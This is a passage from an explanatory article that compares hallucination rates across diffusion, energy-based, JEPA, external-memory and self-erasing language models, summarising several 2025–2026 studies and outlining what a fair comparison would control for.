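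2. The network predicts a token for every blank at once, using the prompt and all tokens filled in so far, on both sides of the blank.
3. The system keeps the predictions it is most confident in and leaves the other positions blank.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no blanks remain.

The probabilities for each blank still come from a softmax, so wrong tokens keep some probability. Filling several blanks in one step adds another risk, because the system chooses each token independently of the others. Suppose a question could be about either Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, or Pierre Curie, born in Paris in 1859. If the model draws the city and the year in the same step, with even odds for each, half of its answers combine one person's city with the other's year. Filling one blank per step avoids this, but then the model needs as many steps as an autoregressive one.

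### Two matched pairs of text models

In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) ran the first controlled comparison of hallucination in autoregressive and diffusion text models. They paired the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar structure and size, and the diffusion model Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights were used to initialize Dream. All four were base models, and the diffusion models used as many denoising steps as tokens.

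The models answered 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia, wrote 250 long answers, and described 2,000 species and medicines that do not exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the results and agreed with human annotators on 84% to 91% of a sample. The row for wrong answers among all questions is calculated from the published rates.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
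| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short questions refused | 28.7% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
| Wrong, of questions answered | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 61% | 75% | 73% | 67% |
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 59% | 73% | 62% | 66% |
| Invented names treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

Guo and Tan conclude that diffusion models hallucinate more, and every error rate in the table supports this for LLaDA. The evidence for Dream is less clear. When it answered, it was wrong more often than Qwen, but it refused more questions and so gave fewer wrong answers overall. It also gave fewer right answers (6.0% against 9.1%).

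These diffusion models probably did poorly partly because they cannot change a token once they have filled in a blank, even if later tokens make it implausible. An early mistake can therefore cause errors in the rest of the answer, much as in an autoregressive model. Extra steps did not help LLaDA, which mostly fills its blanks from left to right. Dream, which fills them in a less sequential order, improved steadily as the number of steps on the long answers rose from 128 to 1,024.

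Guo and Tan also had people label 200 faulty outputs from the diffusion models. They found three kinds of failure, and some outputs showed more than one.

| Failure | What happens | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premature termination | The answer stops abruptly, typically where separately filled parts do not fit together | 18% | 13% |
| Incomplete denoising | Stray symbols or empty phrases remain, often in answers about something rare | 60% | 44% |
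| Context intrusion | The answer jumps to an unrelated topic, such as a coding tutorial, to fit a token filled in further along | 38% | 58% |

The tests may overstate how much more diffusion models mislead people. Most readers would notice some of the failures, such as a medical answer that turns into a coding tutorial. If hallucination means a plausible falsehood, these failures are of a different and less dangerous kind. The diffusion models also had to fill up to 1,024 blanks as one block, which their training had not prepared them for. The comparison did not include newer diffusion models that can edit their own tokens.

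The pattern disappears after instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests. LLaDA2.0-mini treated 39% of the invented names as real, compared with 80% for Ling-mini-2.0, the autoregressive model it was built from. On the short questions they answered, the two models were wrong almost equally often. In long answers, 95% of the tuned Dream model's claims were supported, but it made only 23 claims in total, while the tuned Qwen model made 13,281.

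### Describing pictures

The results for models that describe images are more favourable to diffusion, at least for one model. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, asked six diffusion models and four autoregressive ones to describe 500 photographs, then measured the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture.

| Model | Type | Objects not in the picture | Captions with at least one |
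| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dream-VL | Diffusion | 11.69% | 23.21% |
| InternVL2.5 | Autoregressive | 12.63% | 27.96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Autoregressive | 13.99% | 30.35% |
| LLaVA-Next | Autoregressive | 14.50% | 30.14% |
| Five other diffusion models | Diffusion | 15.13% to 19.75% | 29.67% to 39.35% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Autoregressive | 26.62% | 57.52% |

Dream-VL produced about 116 faulty captions and InternVL2.5 about 140, a difference that could be due to chance. Dream-VL's captions were also slightly shorter, averaging 76 words against 84. The table still shows that a diffusion model can match good autoregressive ones on this task, and that the differences between diffusion models are much larger than the gap between the best model of each type.

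Two further comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the generation method. Dimple, a diffusion model, was trained on the same data as LLaVA-Next, but 19.59% of the objects it mentioned were not in the image, compared with 14.50% for LLaVA-Next. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas made Dimple write from left to right, with the same weights, its rate fell to 16.23%. The same change reduced LaViDa-LLaDA's rate only from 18.43% to 17.50%. The researchers conclude that the order of writing affects fluency much more than hallucination. That fits the LaViDa-LLaDA result, but the change closed about two thirds of the gap between Dimple and LLaVA-Next.

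Their multiple-choice test suggests that diffusion models can also commit to an answer early. LaViDa-LLaDA, a diffusion model, had to identify birds in photographs. It was right 97.7% of the time when the correct option was longer than the others and 6.4% of the time when it was shorter, so it mostly picked long options. When the correct option was shorter, the model's prediction at the first step matched its final answer in 97.3% of cases, even though later steps could have corrected it.

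Diffusion does offer new warning signs, though they are too weak to certify an answer. When writing captions, two of the models tended to fill in objects that were not in the picture 22 to 26 steps later, out of 128, than real ones. In a random pair of one invented and one real object, the invented one came later about 70% of the time for one model and 67% for the other. In *TRE*, Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026) found something similar for text when they measured a model's uncertainty about each token as it filled the token in. The gap in uncertainty between false and correct answers widened sharply in the last steps.

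### Scoring whole answers

An energy-based model gives each complete answer y to a question x a single number, its energy E(x, y). Low energy means a good fit. The model turns energies into probabilities with the same kind of formula as softmax:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible answers. An autoregressive model instead sums over its vocabulary at each step. For a 500-token answer and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 50 million scores. A model that scores whole answers would have to add up 10²⁵⁰⁰ terms. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares the two approaches to paying a debt in instalments or all at once. In practice, developers of energy-based models avoid the full sum by searching or sampling for low-energy answers, which still takes a lot of computation.

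Energy-based models are attractive because they score an answer as a whole and because developers can add energies together. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe an energy that is zero inside a set and a large constant C outside it. Adding this to a language model's energy produces a soft form of output-space confinement. With C = 10, an answer outside the permitted set A(x) is about 1 in 22,000 times as likely as one inside it with the same language-model energy. Because C is finite, answers outside the set can still have a substantial combined probability if there are very many of them.

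An energy learned from text has a more basic limit. LeCun describes the aim of training as low energy near the training data and higher energy elsewhere. If a birthday never appears in the data, training provides no basis for giving the right date a different energy from the 364 wrong ones. Dai and Du also point out that an autoregressive model is itself an energy-based model, whose energy is the sum of the negative logarithms of its token probabilities, so being energy-based does not by itself make a model truthful. No one seems to have published a measurement of hallucination in a text generator that scores whole answers with a learned energy.

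### Predicting meanings instead of words

LeCun's own proposal is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA predicts an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of something, and leaves out details it cannot predict. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor et al., 2025), which LeCun co-authored, applies this to questions about images and videos. If someone asks what happens when a light switch goes down, "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both good answers but share no words. Training moves their embeddings close together, so the model has a single target to predict. A separate decoder turns the predicted embedding into text when a user needs it.

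VL-JEPA performs about as well as established autoregressive models on two tests of whether a model reports objects that aren't there. In these tests it picks the answer from a list, choosing the one whose embedding is nearest to its prediction, so the result does not show how often its decoder would invent something in free text. The design might even add a risk in medicine, because an embedding that drops surface detail could make 10 mg and 100 mg hard to tell apart, though nobody seems to have tested this.

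For ordinary text, JEPA has so far supplemented next-token prediction rather than replaced it. *ER-JEPA* (2026) describes LLM-JEPA, which trains a model both to predict the next token and to match the embeddings of two versions of the same content. The resulting model still writes one token at a time.

### What a new way of writing cannot supply

The main theoretical argument against expecting much from new architectures is that the lower bounds on error for calibrated models apply to any learned distribution over answers, however the model produces it. For example, if a person's birthday appears only once in the training text, or not at all, a diffusion model trained on that text has no more information about it than an autoregressive model does, and has to guess if it answers.

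These bounds leave room for improvement in other kinds of error. Models trained on text from left to right can learn that A is B and still fail to answer that B is A, which researchers call the reversal curse. Atabuzzaman and Thomas credit LLaDA with reducing this problem, though Guo and Tan find that it has not gone away. A different architecture might also reduce errors that snowball from a premature "Yes", if the model could actually revise its first word instead of building on it. A better architecture could help most when the model fails to use information in its training data. If the information is missing, the system needs to get it from another source or abstain.

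### Moving facts out of the weights

Some of the strongest evidence for a design change comes from models that are still autoregressive. Earlier designs such as kNN-LM mixed the model's next-token probabilities with those derived from similar passages in a text store, but left the model's own knowledge in its weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start.

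One method marks facts in the training text, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and copies them to a database. The model isn't trained to predict the marked words, only to learn when to look something up and what to ask for. A model with 382 million parameters trained this way scored 31.9% on the biographies it wrote, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. The score is roughly the share of claims that a trusted source supports.

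*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written query with a vector. When the model produces a special "fact" marker, the program uses the model's internal state at that point to find the closest of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, and pastes that entry's text into the answer. The model then continues writing. Each entry links to its source document, and an operator can correct or delete it without retraining the model.

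| Model with 360 million parameters | SimpleQA (hard short questions) | PopQA (lesser-known subjects) | Biography score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model, same text | 0.3% | 16.2% | 10.0% |
| With external memory | 21.2% | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Same model, memory switched off | 0.7% | 13.5% | 18.7% |

Switching off the memory removed nearly all the gain on short questions, so the facts had moved out of the weights. About a third of the gain on biographies remained, which suggests that the training also changed what the model tends to write.

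A version trained on more web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, about the same as OpenAI's older gpt-4o-mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That score is high for such a small model, but the other two models answered without an external memory.

About two thirds of the claims in its biographies still lacked support. On PopQA, most errors came from retrieving the wrong entry, fewer came from failing to look anything up, and misuse of a correct entry was rare. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. The pasted text can only come from the memory, so it has the usual weaknesses of a permitted list, including any errors in Wikipedia.

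These experiments use very small models, which store few facts. A large model with a search tool already gets some of the same benefit, and Feldman and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval works well with the design's memory. It is unclear how much the design would add to a leading model.

### Letting an autoregressive model erase

The usual software around a model, more than the model itself, prevents it from taking back a token. A program can delete the last hundred tokens and have the model generate new ones. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, train models to work this way. Their method, E³RL, divides an answer into segments and measures the model's uncertainty in each, mainly by entropy, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the program erases the segment and the model writes it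 again. The threshold rises with each attempt, and after a maximum number of attempts the program keeps whatever the model has written.

With Qwen3-8B, E³RL averaged 58.4% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.0% for the best of four other training methods. The gain is useful but falls well short of ending an "autoregressive curse", and Wang and colleagues did not test the method on factual questions.

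Erasing by uncertainty probably helps less with facts, because a model can be confidently wrong. If a model gives Canberra 78.6%, Sydney 17.5% and Melbourne 3.9% as the capital of Australia, the entropy is about 0.62. If it gave Sydney 99% and Canberra 1%, the entropy would be only 0.06, so the program would be more likely to erase a correct "Canberra" in the first case than an incorrect "Sydney" in the second. An exact checker would do better, but it would help any architecture.

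### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test would train the competing architectures on the same text with the same amount of computation, then compare them at the same abstention rate with the same grader. None of the closest existing comparisons does all of this.

| Comparison | Training data | Computation | Abstention | Grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Same starting weights, then extra training for Dream | Not matched | 27% and 18% | Same |
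| Dimple and LLaVA-Next | Same, according to Atabuzzaman and Thomas | Not reported as matched | Not measured | Same |
| External memory and ordinary model | Same text, plus AI-written labels for the memory model | Same number of steps | Not matched | Same |

Equal computation is hard to define for two architectures that need different amounts of training. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one small model of each kind on the same children's stories for 20,000 steps. The autoregressive model was at its best after 14,000 steps and then got worse, while the diffusion model was still improving when training ended, so the result of the comparison may depend on how long the models are trained. The diffusion model also had 32% more parameters, and Vicentino did not measure factual accuracy. A fair test should let each design stop at its own best point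 within a shared budget, and should count the computation used to write answers as well as to train.

Testers could equalise abstention by ranking each model's answers by confidence and comparing error rates when every model answers, say, 70% of the questions. Graders should not know which model wrote an answer, and should count garbled text separately from plausible falsehoods. Sorting the questions by how often the training text contains the answer would also help, because theory predicts little difference between designs on facts that never appear there.

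The test would have to be large. Testers need about 2,300 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 1% at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 235,000 from each to distinguish 2 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000.
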